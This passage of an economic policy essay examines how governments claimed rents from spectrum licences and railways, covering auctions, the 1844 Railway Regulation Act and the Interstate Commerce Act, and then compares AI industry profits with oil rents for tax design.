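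Poughkeepsie, New York, provides a small test. The state's Board of Regents, which oversees education, asked the FCC to reserve Channel 21, which the FCC had meant for commercial use. A company that wanted to broadcast there objected. Broadcasting Telecasting records that nobody objected when the board suggested reserving an additional channel instead. Both requests came at the same stage of the same proceeding, so timing cannot explain the different reactions. Companies resisted when they were already counting on a particular channel, even if they had no licence for it. The company in the lobbying example behaves the same way once success becomes likely.

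The reserved channels were also less valuable on average. Only 80 of the 242 were VHF, where Levin later found nearly all the rent. One commissioner, George Sterling, accepted the UHF reservations but doubted that most of the VHF ones were wise, according to Television Digest (1951). The FCC could be generous because it had just added 70 UHF channels to the 12 existing VHF ones. If it had reserved a quarter of the VHF channels in the largest cities, the industry would probably have fought it much harder.

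Many of the reserved channels stayed empty for years because schools and universities had no money to build stations. According to the Price study of how Congress dealt with educational television, it was generally recognised five years after the order that reserving channels was not enough. In *To Serve the Public Interest*, Blakely (1979) recalls how a Ford Foundation fund he worked for negotiated with universities and community groups and helped them start stations. Congress approved 32 million dollars for equipment in 1962 and set up regular funding in 1967. In 2025 it withdrew 1.1 billion dollars that it had already promised to public broadcasting. The channels are still reserved, but the money to run the stations did not last as long because it depended on Congress's continuing support.

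### From lotteries to auctions

The idea of charging for licences was nearly as old as the Radio Act. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) lists more than two dozen failed proposals between 1927 and 1992. The House of Representatives passed licence fees in 1932, but they did not become law. In 1958 Congressman Henry Reuss introduced a bill to auction television licences. The FCC charged fees from 1970 until the courts ruled that it lacked the authority and made it refund the money.

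The FCC usually held hearings to decide which applicant for a licence would best serve the public. In the early 1980s it had to award more than 1,400 licences for mobile phone networks and asked Congress for permission to auction them, but Congress allowed only a lottery. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many from companies that existed only on paper and had paid specialists to prepare the documents. Winners could sell their licences to real phone companies. Hazlett estimates that the applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, and that the Treasury lost several times as much.

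Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993, as part of President Clinton's first budget. In July 1994 the FCC sold ten national licences for paging services for 617 million dollars, and by April 1996 total winning bids had passed 20 billion dollars.

The 1993 law is an example of grandfathering, which means applying a new rule only to newcomers. Existing licence holders could renew without bidding, and free-to-air television and radio stations were exempt from the auctions. Congress even exempted people still waiting for the draw in a lottery for "wireless cable" licences.

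Hazlett argues that free licences had given politicians influence over broadcasters, who needed to renew them. Phone companies make no programmes, so Congress gave up little influence by charging them, and by the 1990s their frequencies had become very valuable. This explanation fits the exemptions well, but so does the simpler one that broadcasters were a strong lobby and future phone companies were not.

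Exempting existing licences, known as grandfathering, makes a charge easier to pass but reduces what it raises. Suppose there are ten existing licences and ten new ones, each worth 100. A charge of 50 on all of them would raise 1,000, but each existing holder would lose 50 and so would be willing to spend 20 to block the bill. A charge on the new licences alone would raise only 500, but few of the companies that would pay it would know yet that they were going to win a licence. Australia used the same kind of exemption to get its 1987 petroleum tax past its strongest opponents.

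As television moved to digital signals, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 reserved the first digital licences for existing stations. Each station received a second channel free of charge so that it could broadcast in both formats during the change. Some estimates put the value of these channels at up to 70 billion dollars. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the plan corporate welfare and held up the bill for a time, but the FCC began to assign the channels in 1997.

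The stations were to return their old channels by 2006. But Congress allowed a delay in any market where fewer than 85 per cent of households could receive digital signals, and the switch to digital ended only in June 2009. An auction of the returned frequencies in 2008 raised about 19 billion dollars. In 2017 the FCC took back more television frequencies for mobile phones, and this time it paid the stations. Phone companies bid 19.8 billion dollars, of which about 10 billion went to 175 stations that gave up or changed their channels.

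Many of the owners whom the FCC paid in 2017 had bought their frequencies from someone else, so the payments were not a second windfall for them. The original windfall, from channels given out for nothing, had gone to earlier owners. Stations had changed hands for decades at prices that included the frequency, as WEAF did in 1926. Chennells saw the same difficulty in Britain's tax on the privatised utilities. The longer a government leaves a rent in private hands, the more of its present holders have paid full price for it.

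### Europe's 3G auctions

In 2000 and 2001 European governments licensed frequencies for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, which were meant to bring the internet to handsets. Nine countries auctioned very similar licences within 18 months, and revenue per head differed more than thirtyfold between them. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares these auctions.

| Country | Date | Licences sold | Bidders | Euros per head |
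|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March–April 2000 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 6 | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Most of these were ascending auctions, in which the price rises until nobody wants to bid more. A weak bidder knows that a strong one can always outbid it, so it may not enter. Established phone companies were strong bidders because they already had customers and masts. Britain had four such companies but offered five licences, so at least one had to go to a newcomer, and nine newcomers took part. The Netherlands copied the British rules but had five established companies and five licences. Several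 strong foreign companies joined Dutch ones instead of bidding against them. The only independent newcomer, Versatel, stopped bidding after a rival threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The Dutch government had expected almost 10 billion euros and received less than 3 billion.

In Switzerland, nine companies had planned to bid for four licences, but the government allowed them to merge their bids, and in the last week the number of bidders fell to four. The government tried to change the rules, but the companies successfully argued that it was legally bound by the original ones, and they paid little more than the minimum price. Denmark later used sealed bids, in which each company makes one offer without knowing the others. This gives newcomers some chance of winning, so established companies have to bid seriously. Denmark raised almost twice what analysts had expected, and one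 established company failed to win a licence.

Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he has some reason to credit good design. The other obvious explanation is that investors lost faith in 3G. An index of European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and by nearly half between the Swiss and Danish ones. This explains the low prices of 2001 but not the Swiss result, because analysts still expected 400 to 600 euros per head a week before that sale. Klemperer had also warned in the Dutch press before the Netherlands' auction that it would attract few newcomers, which is better evidence for the importance of design than an explanation made afterwards.

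Britain also gained from going first. It had started planning in 1997 and deliberately held its auction before any company knew which newcomers were strong. After that, the weak newcomers knew who they were and mostly stayed out of later auctions. Winners could also make deals with losers more easily, because everyone had seen how high each company would bid. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that uncertainty about who will win makes rivals readier to agree on sharing, whereas in the 3G auctions it made them readier to pay.

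With an early auction, the government also does not have to forecast the rent, because the bidders do. Britain collected 39 billion euros before anyone had made money from 3G, and did not have to return any of it when the market collapsed. A tax on profits would have brought in little for years.

But companies that pay, or agree to pay, too much can ask for relief. France set a fixed price of 4.95 billion euros for each of four licences and planned to choose between the applicants on merit. Only two companies had applied by January 2001. Klemperer thinks others probably valued the licences at that price but held out for a lower one. Later that year the government cut the price to 619 million euros plus 1 per cent of 3G revenue and extended the licences from 15 to 20 years, including for the two companies that had accepted the original terms. A third company bought a licence in 2002, and Free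 bought the last one at the end of 2009 for 240 million euros.

Something similar happened in America, where the FCC let small companies buy phone licences on credit in 1996 and, when some of them went bankrupt, eased the payment terms for others. France and America gave better terms to companies that had bid too much, but the Swiss government could not get more from companies that had paid too little.

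### Clearing the C-band

Some governments now pay companies to give up frequencies they received free. In the United States, satellite companies had never bid for the C-band, a range around 4 gigahertz that they used to deliver television programmes to broadcasters and cable networks. Phone companies wanted part of the band for 5G, and in 2018 the largest satellite companies proposed selling it to them privately. Senator John Kennedy objected that foreign companies would collect billions for a public asset, and the FCC decided to hold a public auction instead.

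The FCC's order of early 2020 required the satellite companies to clear 300 megahertz by the end of 2025. If they finished two years earlier, five of them would share up to $9.7 billion, including $4.9 billion for Intelsat and $4.0 billion for SES. They would also be reimbursed for the cost of moving. The phone companies had to pay all this on top of their bids, which came to $81 billion.

The FCC could have changed the satellite companies' licences without paying them to move quickly, since the 1927 waiver, by then part of the Communications Act, applied to them too. It paid them 9.7 billion dollars because it thought having 5G two years earlier was worth more than that. The companies had bargaining power because only they could move their customers quickly. The public still did much better than it would have under the private sale. The payments came to about 12 per cent of the winning bids,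 which went to the Treasury.

An auction does not capture gains in a licence's value after the sale. In 2025 EchoStar, an American satellite and phone company, agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about 23 billion dollars and others to SpaceX for about 17 billion. It had bought the licences going to AT&T at auctions in 2017 and 2022 for roughly 13.5 billion. Part of the difference covers years of interest, and EchoStar keeps the rest, apart from ordinary tax.

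Congress let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023. President Trump's budget law of July 2025 restored it until 2034 and ordered the government to sell at least 800 megahertz, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to raise about 85 billion dollars. The FCC must auction at least 100 megahertz of the remaining C-band by July 2027. SES, which bought Intelsat in July 2025, is the largest user of that band and will again be able to ask for payment to move quickly.

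## Railway laws passed before and after the companies grew powerful

Legislators had to choose terms for the new railway industry almost a century before they did so for radio. Each British line needed its own Act of Parliament, which let a company buy the land along its route and capped the toll it could charge for using the track. Parliament expected several firms to run trains on the same line and compete for passengers. In 1839 a parliamentary committee found that this could not work, because rivals could not get water for their engines or use the stations, so the company that owned the track had a monopoly on it.

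James Morrison, a draper and member of parliament, warned of railway monopolies in 1836, when few lines existed. *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) recounts his argument that the first company between two towns would take the best route and could drive off any newcomer by temporarily cutting its charges. He wanted every railway Act to let Parliament revise the charges at regular intervals, while leaving shareholders a fair return. He thought a limit on dividends would fail because a company could pass profits to its owners under other names. Parliament did not take up his proposal, so the first main lines received permanent rights with no review date.

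### The Railway Regulation Act of 1844

By 1844 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and companies were asking Parliament for about 1,000 more. William Gladstone, the minister responsible for railways as President of the Board of Trade, set up a committee to decide what the state should ask in return. The committee hoped at first for an agreement with every company. When that proved impossible, it confined its main proposals to lines that Parliament had not yet authorised. The bill became law in August, and Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* sets out its three main devices:

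1. An option to buy. From 21 years after Parliament authorised a new line, the Treasury could buy it for 25 times its average annual profit over the previous three years.
2. A power to revise charges. After the same 21 years, if a line's profit had averaged at least 10 per cent of its share capital for three years, the Treasury could cut its charges to bring the profit down to 10 per cent. In return, it had to make up any shortfall below 10 per cent.
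3. A compulsory cheap train. On every weekday, companies had to run at least one train each way that served every station, averaged at least 12 miles an hour, had seats and shelter from the weather, and cost no more than a penny a mile.

Most of the network was authorised after the option and the power over charges became law. The speculative boom known as the railway mania peaked in 1846, when Parliament passed 263 Acts for new railways. All of those lines were subject to the 1844 terms. Lines authorised before 1844, including the most profitable routes, were exempt.

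The option was worth less than it sounds, because the purchase price rose with profits. A line with £1 million of capital would cost the Treasury £1 million if it earned 4 per cent and £2.5 million if it earned 10 per cent. The state would therefore pay shareholders in full for any rent the line was already earning, and could gain only if profits grew after the purchase or it ran the line better. If the profit was below 10 per cent, the company could also ask an arbitrator to raise the price on the ground that its prospects were good.

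### The railway interest in parliament

Railway shareholders and directors sat in the House of Commons, and Gladstone told the House that his own family owned as much railway property as any in the country. Before the main debate on his bill in July 1844, a deputation of directors representing 50 million pounds of capital asked the prime minister, Robert Peel, to postpone the bill to the next session. According to Hansard, one company also urged its shareholders to lobby every member of parliament they could reach. Peel read out a letter from a shareholder, a grocer in Deptford, who had refused to do so.

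Gladstone and Peel both argued against delaying the bill. Peel said that Parliament had received 60 applications for railway bills that session and could expect as many in the next, so a year's delay would strengthen the monopoly. Gladstone warned that in a year the companies would be twice as strong and no more moderate. Their opponents answered that members had only had three weeks to read a very long volume of evidence, and that the companies would probably agree to a better bill in a year.

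The fiercest opponents were the old companies, although the bill exempted them from purchase and revision. They feared that Parliament would later force the same terms on them. Gladstone also blamed the parliamentary agents, the specialists whom companies paid to steer their bills through the House. The committee had published its purchase plan in early April, and for two months nobody objected. A later report proposed that the Board of Trade should examine railway bills first, which would have reduced the agents' fees. Within days of members receiving that report, and before the bill was in print, a firm of agents had called a meeting to organise resistance. If Gladstone was right, part of the opposition to a public claim on railways came from people who owned no railway but earned their living from the existing procedure.

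The House let the bill proceed only in a weaker form. The committee had wanted the option to buy railways to open after 15 years, but the Act made it 21. Members also struck out a clause giving horse-drawn coaches access to station yards. The Act states that Parliament had not decided for or against buying railways, and that the Treasury could use neither the option nor the power over charges without a further Act. Requiring a further Act was less of a concession than it looks, because Gladstone had never intended ministers to buy a railway without Parliament's consent.

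Gladstone had considered having Parliament simply declare that it might change the terms later. He rejected this because the declaration would either have no effect or frighten investors, who would ask when the change would come and what they would be paid. Hansard's *Railways Bill* records that when a later government brought in another railway bill in 1847, critics called the bill a breach of the contract of 1844. Gladstone had meant the 1844 option to keep Parliament free, but these critics treated it as a promise not to ask for more.

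### Why the option lapsed and the cheap trains lasted

The option first became available in January 1866. Gladstone, by then chancellor of the exchequer, privately favoured buying the railways and leasing them out for short periods. He complained in 1865 that the companies had too much influence and "were becoming powers in the state". At his urging the government appointed a royal commission, which reported in 1867 that the purchase clauses were unusable.

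Bailey gives two of the commission's reasons against purchase. Many lines contained stretches that Parliament had authorised before 1844, so the Treasury could have bought only pieces of a network. The companies had also not kept the standard accounts that the Act required for the three years before the option opened, so nobody could compare their profits. The commission did not want to prosecute them for this. William Galt, a campaigner for state ownership, told the commission that he thought a compulsory purchase of railways worth 400 or 500 million pounds was out of the question.

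The power over charges was no more useful. By 1865 railways were earning about 4 per cent on their capital, far below the 10 per cent at which the power could be used, partly because so many companies had built competing lines. The committee had taken evidence when the main lines paid 8 to 10 per cent, and it set a threshold that suited those lines but not later ones. Morrison had complained in 1848 that 10 per cent was too generous. Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, but under a new law with its own terms of compensation.

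Bailey thinks Gladstone's regulation might have worked if Parliament had passed it twenty years earlier, before anyone had laid a mile of track. An earlier law would have covered the main lines, but it would not have produced usable accounts or a better threshold. Parliament in 1824 would have known even less than Gladstone did about how much a railway could earn.

The cheap trains could run without a further Act, public money or anyone calculating profits. A company that failed to run them owed up to 20 pounds a day, and those that complied paid no passenger tax on the fares. The obligation also applied to old companies once they came back to Parliament for new powers, as growing railways had to do. The Board of Trade could relax every condition except the fare, so it could adjust the rules as trains became faster and more comfortable. In 1883 Parliament required more cheap trains and widened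 the tax exemption.

The obligation probably cost the companies little. According to figures the reformer Edwin Chadwick published in 1859, the average third-class fare in England was 0.87 pence a mile, already below the legal limit. The companies may have learned from the compulsory trains that poor passengers were good business, or fares might have fallen anyway. Either way, the companies had little reason to fight the rule, while several million travellers would have noticed its repeal.

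### American land in return for cheap transport

The United States gave its railways land as well as rights of way. Congress granted about 94 million acres directly to companies and a large additional amount through the states. From 1850, its grants to the states usually required the railways to carry government traffic "free from toll or other charges".

Officials found almost at once that they could not apply the free-service requirement literally. During the Civil War the Illinois Central carried so many troops and supplies that free service would have ruined it, so the War Department paid two thirds of the usual rate. *History of Public Land Law Development* describes how Congress extended the same terms to damaged railways in Missouri, then in 1874 forbade the department to pay anything. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court decided that the government was entitled to free use of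 the track but not of the trains and crews, so it had to pay the normal charge less a fair deduction. In 1882 Congress capped payment at half the normal rate.

The terms also varied between railways. Congress let the companies that built the transcontinental lines charge the government a fair price, no higher than private customers paid. In Kansas, one railway had to carry government goods free while another could bill for them in full.

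Even at half price the condition was valuable, and it became more valuable with every war. Government auditors enforced it strictly. Time's *Railroad* reports a case in which the Southern Railway sent a government shipment by the most direct route. The auditors would pay only what the freight would have cost on a much longer route that included some land-grant track, and the Supreme Court agreed. Railways that had received no land often matched the discount to win government business, so the government also paid less on many lines that did not owe it the lower rate.

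Congress ended the discount for civilian goods in 1940 and for troops and military supplies in December 1945, when, according to the chapter *Land Grants for Railroads and Internal Improvements*, it was saving the government enormous sums. In 1945 a House committee estimated that the discount had cost the railways more than 900 million dollars in total, about twice what the land had been worth to them. The committee was arguing for repeal, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, and the total covers ninety years without adjusting for changes in prices. Even half that amount would make the discount one of the more productive public claims in railway history. Congress had asked for it while the companies still needed land, and later governments collected it by paying smaller bills.

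### The power to amend the Pacific railway charters

In 1819 the Supreme Court ruled in the Dartmouth College case that a charter is a contract, which a state may not alter against the holder's will. Legislatures responded by reserving, in new charters, the power to change them later. Congress did the same when it chartered and subsidised the railway to the Pacific. The Act of 1862 allowed it to amend the terms with "due regard for the rights of said companies", and the Act of 1864 allowed it to alter, amend or repeal the law at any time, without that condition.

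Besides granting the companies land, Congress lent them government bonds to sell. The Union Pacific, building west from the Missouri River, received about $27 million in bonds, and the Central Pacific, building east from California, received nearly as much. The bonds ran for 30 years at 6 per cent. The government paid the bondholders' interest, which would total about $49 million on the Union Pacific's bonds, and the companies would not have to repay most of it until the end of the term. By the 1870s the railway was open, investigators had exposed large-scale corruption in its management, and the companies were paying dividends. Members of Congress feared that no money would be left to repay the debt when it fell due.

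The Thurman Act of May 1878 required the companies to put part of their income each year into a sinking fund, which is money a borrower saves to repay a debt. The reference article *Sinking Fund Cases* gives the amount as 25 per cent of their annual net earnings. The companies objected that, under their contract with the government, they owed nothing more until the bonds matured.

In 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in the *Sinking-Fund Cases*, with three justices dissenting. The majority relied on the reserved power and distinguished past contracts from future conduct. Congress "cannot unmake contracts that have already been made" (quoted from OpenJurist), but it could tell the companies how to prepare to meet them. The Act did not bring forward the repayment date or increase the debt. The ruling also covered the Central Pacific, which California had chartered, because the company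 had accepted powers and money from Congress. One dissenting justice, in an opinion reproduced in Cetient's *Union Pacific Railroad v. United States*, argued that a government that signs a contract has "laid aside its sovereignty" and has no more right than anyone else to change the terms.

Settlements in 1897 and 1899 secured about 58 million dollars from each of the two companies, roughly what they still owed. The sinking fund supplied only part of this, and a recovery in railway profits in the late 1890s helped a lot. Still, the reserved power had let Congress act against two rich companies fourteen years after it last set their terms. Norway, by contrast, lost in court after it changed a payment date on its old oil licences.

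### Regulating freight rates after the network existed

Most American railways had no limit on their profits, and farmers who lived near only one line had to pay whatever it charged. In the 1870s several Midwestern states passed the Granger laws, named after a farmers' association, which set maximum charges for railways and grain warehouses. The owners sued. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about Chicago grain warehouses, the Supreme Court held that a state may regulate private property "affected with a public interest", even if the owners had built up their business before the law existed. In a railway case it decided with *Munn*, the Court also relied on the reserved power in Wisconsin's constitution.

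The states could therefore regulate late, but they soon lost much of this power. In October 1886 the Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that only Congress could regulate traffic that crossed state lines, which included most long journeys. The House, where rural shippers were strong, and the Senate, where railways were strong, had been deadlocked for about a decade, but they agreed on a compromise within six weeks of the ruling.

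The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable rates and publish them, and banned pooling, in which rival companies shared out traffic or revenue. It also forbade a railway to charge more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first large federal regulatory agency, to enforce these rules.

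The commission lost most of its early court cases. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given it the power to set rates, and in another case it read the short-journey rule so narrowly that railways could ignore it wherever they faced competition at the far end. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint and made its orders binding unless a court stopped them. Congress restored the short-journey rule in 1910. Effective control came more than thirty years after the first Granger laws, by which time railways were among the largest companies in the country.

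### Who gained from the 1887 Act

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railways wanted federal regulation because their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing and a commission could enforce them. If he was right, the late law gave the established railways what they wanted. The older view was that it protected farmers and other shippers from monopoly.

Economists have tested these accounts with share prices. If investors expect a law to raise a company's profits, its shares should rise when the law becomes likely, by more than the movement of the whole market would explain. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, used monthly prices from 1884 to 1888 to look for unusual gains in the months around the *Wabash* ruling and the months when the new commission began to interpret the Act.

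| Companies | Unusual rise in share price, both periods together |
|---|---|
| Coal mines, which shipped over short routes | 15.8% |
| Railways in the South | 13.1% |
| Railways between the Midwest and the East Coast | 11.0% |
| Railways in the West | 4.6% |
| Railways with mainly short routes | 4.1% |
| Railways across Iowa | 2.3% |

The gains in the first three rows were statistically significant. Gilligan and colleagues estimate, in what they call a crude calculation, that the Act added 461 million dollars to the value of the country's railways.

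A ban on charging more for a short journey than for a longer one can help both the railway and its short-haul customers. Suppose a railway carries 100 tons to a small town where it has no rival, at 12 dollars a ton, and 100 tons to a big city farther away where it has several, at 8 dollars a ton, taking in 2,000 dollars in total. The 1887 Act stops it from charging more for the town than for the city. Any cut in the city price then forces a cut in the town price too, so every railway on the route becomes less willing to undercut the others. If both prices settle at 11 dollars and traffic stays the same, the railway takes in 2,200 dollars, the town's shippers pay less and the city's shippers pay more. Freight rates did move in this direction after 1887. Short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose moderately, although rising demand may explain part of the long-haul increase.

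This differs from Kolko's account, because the railways gain without any agreement among themselves. Gilligan and colleagues found that share prices rose more for railways with high returns, which probably had more captive customers. Kolko's theory would predict a larger rise for railways whose private cartels had often broken down, but they did not find one. The ban on pooling also fits poorly with a law meant to enforce a cartel. But the comparison rests on only five groups of railways. *Wabash* also ended much state regulation, so some of the gain may reflect relief from the Granger laws rather than hope of a federal law. Their 1990 published version is more cautious and reports that the commission's first rulings took back some of the railways' gains.

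Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, comes closer to Kolko's view. She found that the Act raised railway share prices and that the court decisions of the 1890s, which weakened the commission, lowered them. If the commission had mainly been hurting the railways, investors should have welcomed those decisions. However, Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that such tests detect little, because investors usually anticipate the official announcement. A test may therefore miss real effects, and its results depend on the dates chosen.

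Share prices at the time are also no guide to what a regulator will do twenty years later. Marc Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, describes how shippers gradually gained influence over the commission. The commission refused to let rates rise with costs, and some historians blame it for the railways' later insolvencies. *Sunsetting the ICC* reports that when lorries began to take the railways' business, Congress brought lorries under the commission in 1935 instead of deregulating the railways. The commission survived until 1995. This late regulation lasted partly because it benefited businesses with freight to send, which were far easier to organise than taxpayers with a small share in a public fund.

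### Options, conditions and reserved powers

| Device | Example | What a later government had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Purchase and revision of charges, Britain, 1844 | Pass another Act, and find the money | Never used |
| Condition | Cheap trains, Britain, 1844 | Enforce it | Extended in 1883 |
| Condition | Reduced rates on land-grant railways, United States, from 1850 | Pay the lower bill | Lasted until 1945 |
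| Reserved power | Pacific railway Acts, 1862 and 1864 | Pass an amendment and defend it in court | Used in 1878, upheld in 1879 |

A condition works best when legislators already know what they want from the industry. Cheap travel and cheap troop transport were useful however profitable the railways became, and neither condition depended on measuring profit. Both also gave somebody an immediate benefit, which fits Pierson's account of lasting laws. But a condition covers only what legislators thought to include, and neither of these gave the public a share of the railways' profits.

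An option is meant to deal with uncertainty, but the British one required Parliament to guess a date, a price and a level of profit. The guesses turned out badly, and the railways had two decades to grow before anyone could use the option. A trigger, like the price threshold in Britain's planned oil levy, removes the need for a second vote, but Parliament must still choose a sensible threshold.

A reserved power is the easiest of these devices to adopt early because it requires no forecast. Members of Congress in 1864 did not have to know that the Pacific companies would pay dividends while owing the government money. The power's weakness is that the legislature must vote again to use it, and by then the companies may be strong enough to defeat the vote. Congress won in 1878, but its position was unusually strong because the companies had disgraced themselves and owed the government money.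 Gladstone's worry that an open-ended power would scare investors has some merit, but the Pacific companies accepted one and still raised their capital, with a great deal of public help.

Any claim on profits also depends on access to the company's accounts. The British Act required proper accounts only in the last three years before the option opened, and by then each company had its own way of keeping them. In the United States, the Hepburn Act gave the commission power to prescribe a uniform system of accounts nineteen years after Congress first told it to judge whether rates were reasonable.

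## How far AI profits resemble oil rents

Oil, radio and railway companies needed something that only the state could give. Norway owned the seabed, Congress controlled the frequencies, and a British railway could not buy the land along its route without an Act of Parliament. AI companies need less from governments. Their industry also differs from oil in its fixed investments, where the profit ends up and how easily that profit can be moved abroad. Each difference affects whether a government gains or loses bargaining power by waiting.

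### Who owns the asset

When Norway taxed oil heavily in 1975, it could argue that the state owned the oil and was collecting its due. No government can argue this about AI, because private companies own most of the models, chips and data centres. But states do control some of what the industry needs. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* lists spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits among the scarce resources that could earn more rent as AI spreads.

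Control over grid connections also gives local authorities some leverage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio's utilities commission requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects households from paying for new grid capacity if the expected demand never appears. The rule shows that a state can set terms before it connects a new site, though it gives the public no share of the profit.

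A government with no stake in AI companies can still buy one through the kind of public fund that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The company had no say in the work.) But a fund that buys shares on the market pays for the profits investors already expect, whereas Norway claimed its seabed before anyone had put a price on it. In the theory section's example, a project has a 10 per cent chance of yielding 100, so a claim on half the yield is worth about 5 beforehand and 50 after a success. A fund that buys the claim beforehand pays about 5 for it and gains nothing on average.

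The fund would insure the public, because it would grow just when AI reduces wages and income tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood see the same benefit in windfall clauses, but those work only if the companies honour them. Waiting to set up a fund makes this insurance more expensive, because share prices rise as AI companies become more likely to succeed.

### What is sunk and what can move

The obsolescing bargain favours governments only if a company has already spent its money on something it cannot move, such as an oil platform. AI companies often spend money on things they can move. A company cannot recover the cost of training a model, but it can copy the model to another country. It can also move its chips, though they lose value within a few years. Only the buildings, power lines and cooling systems are as fixed as a platform.

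A government that hosts data centres gains some power over their owners once the centres are built, but almost none over the models that run inside them. Its power over the buildings is also limited, because the owner must keep buying new chips and can respond to a tax by letting the site age. Oil fields need further investment too, but usually at a slower pace.

Long contracts also tie companies down. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy 518 billion dollars' worth of computing and largely cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the figure at 441 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at roughly 800 billion. On any of these figures, the company could not quickly cut its spending in response to a new tax, so its position is a little like that of Phillips at Ekofisk. But it owes the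 money to its suppliers, whichever government taxes it. A company with such large fixed bills can also plead hardship, as the phone companies did in France and America after they bid too much for their licences.

### Where the profit is now

Oil has a world price that a tax office can use to check what a company reports. Income from AI passes along a chain of chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing, laboratories that train models, and businesses that use them. Any of these companies may keep the rent.

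Much of the profit from AI currently goes to Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips it runs on. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of 115.8 billion dollars, of which 107.6 billion came from data centres. Its operating income was 77.5 billion, up from 36.0 billion a year earlier, or 67 cents on each dollar of sales. That quarter it paid shareholders 28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks, which suggests that it earned more than it could usefully invest.

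Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Nvidia's operating income in one quarter was almost five times Anthropic's revenue for that half-year.

However, the loss is a poor measure of the business. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and had to value them more highly as its share price rose. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at 3.9 billion dollars. In 2025 it lost 42 billion dollars, of which 34 billion was also an accounting charge. A tax on reported profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic, because investors' growing confidence in the company had produced a large loss in its accounts.

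Nvidia's rent is already visible, so any special claim on it would be late. The AI laboratories' rent shows up in their share prices but hardly in their profits, and it may never arrive or may go to someone else. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) think that AI companies are charging low prices for now to grow quickly, which implies higher prices later. Strong competition would instead keep prices low and pass the rent to users. In Nayebi's model, most of the rent that moves to users does so when a few rivals replace a monopoly, and going from ten companies to twenty-five changes little.

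A government that waited would therefore learn more about which companies to tax than Norway would have learned about oil. A law that named today's laboratories could repeat the mistake of the British railway Act of 1844, whose profit threshold suited the lines that were rich when Parliament passed it. A tax on rent in any company avoids having to guess who will win, but it has to separate rent from the reward for past risk. In the theory example, the project cost 6, so the company shows a profit of 94 after a success, although its expected gain beforehand was only 4. Korinek and Lockwood warn that officials who look only at the winners will mistake such returns for pure rent.

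### Profits that cross borders

Most countries will use AI that foreign companies own. Wossnig (2026) simulates such a country, modelled on Britain, in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. Robots in the simulation earn an ordinary return, while AI earns a rent that leaves the country as a licence fee. Taxes on company profits, robots and computing mostly miss this fee.

Suppose a British subsidiary sells AI services for 100, pays 80 to its foreign parent for the right to use the model and spends 15 on staff and offices. A 25 per cent tax on its remaining profit of 5 raises 1.25. A 5 per cent tax on the fee as it leaves the country raises 4. Norway stopped oil companies from shifting profits in a similar way by having officials set the taxable price of oil. Officials can do this because they can see the prices at which others sell oil, but they have no comparable price for the right to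 run a particular company's best model.

Wossnig assumes that the rent stays at about an eighth of output, but in the simulation foreigners still come to own about 70 per cent of the country's capital because they reinvest what they earn. If the rent doubles as AI spreads, the transfer is larger and faster. The results depend on simplifications, such as an economy that always runs at full capacity, and Wossnig presents them as comparisons between taxes, not forecasts.

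On this account, an importing country loses by waiting because a growing share of its wealth moves beyond the reach of its taxes on residents. Its customers stay in the country, which gives it a lasting advantage. But a threat to tax or exclude a foreign service becomes less credible once hospitals and banks cannot work without it.

Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income going to computers and robots to rise towards 100 per cent once AI can do every essential task. They assume that software and hardware need each other and that software will improve faster, which would make hardware scarce. This income would be easier to find and tax because machines have a physical location. But machines, unlike oil fields, can be built. Part of their income is therefore the ordinary return needed to get them built, and a heavy tax would reduce the number built.

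### Which taxes fit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more work, but people still own the machines and spend the income. Taxes on wages then fail. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much less people work when their pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 per cent of output when capital earns a third of all income, and under 10 per cent when it earns nine-tenths. Korinek and Lockwood would shift to taxes on consumption, which reach wages and old wealth alike when people spend them, and do not penalise saving. They would tax computing power at this stage only as a fallback.

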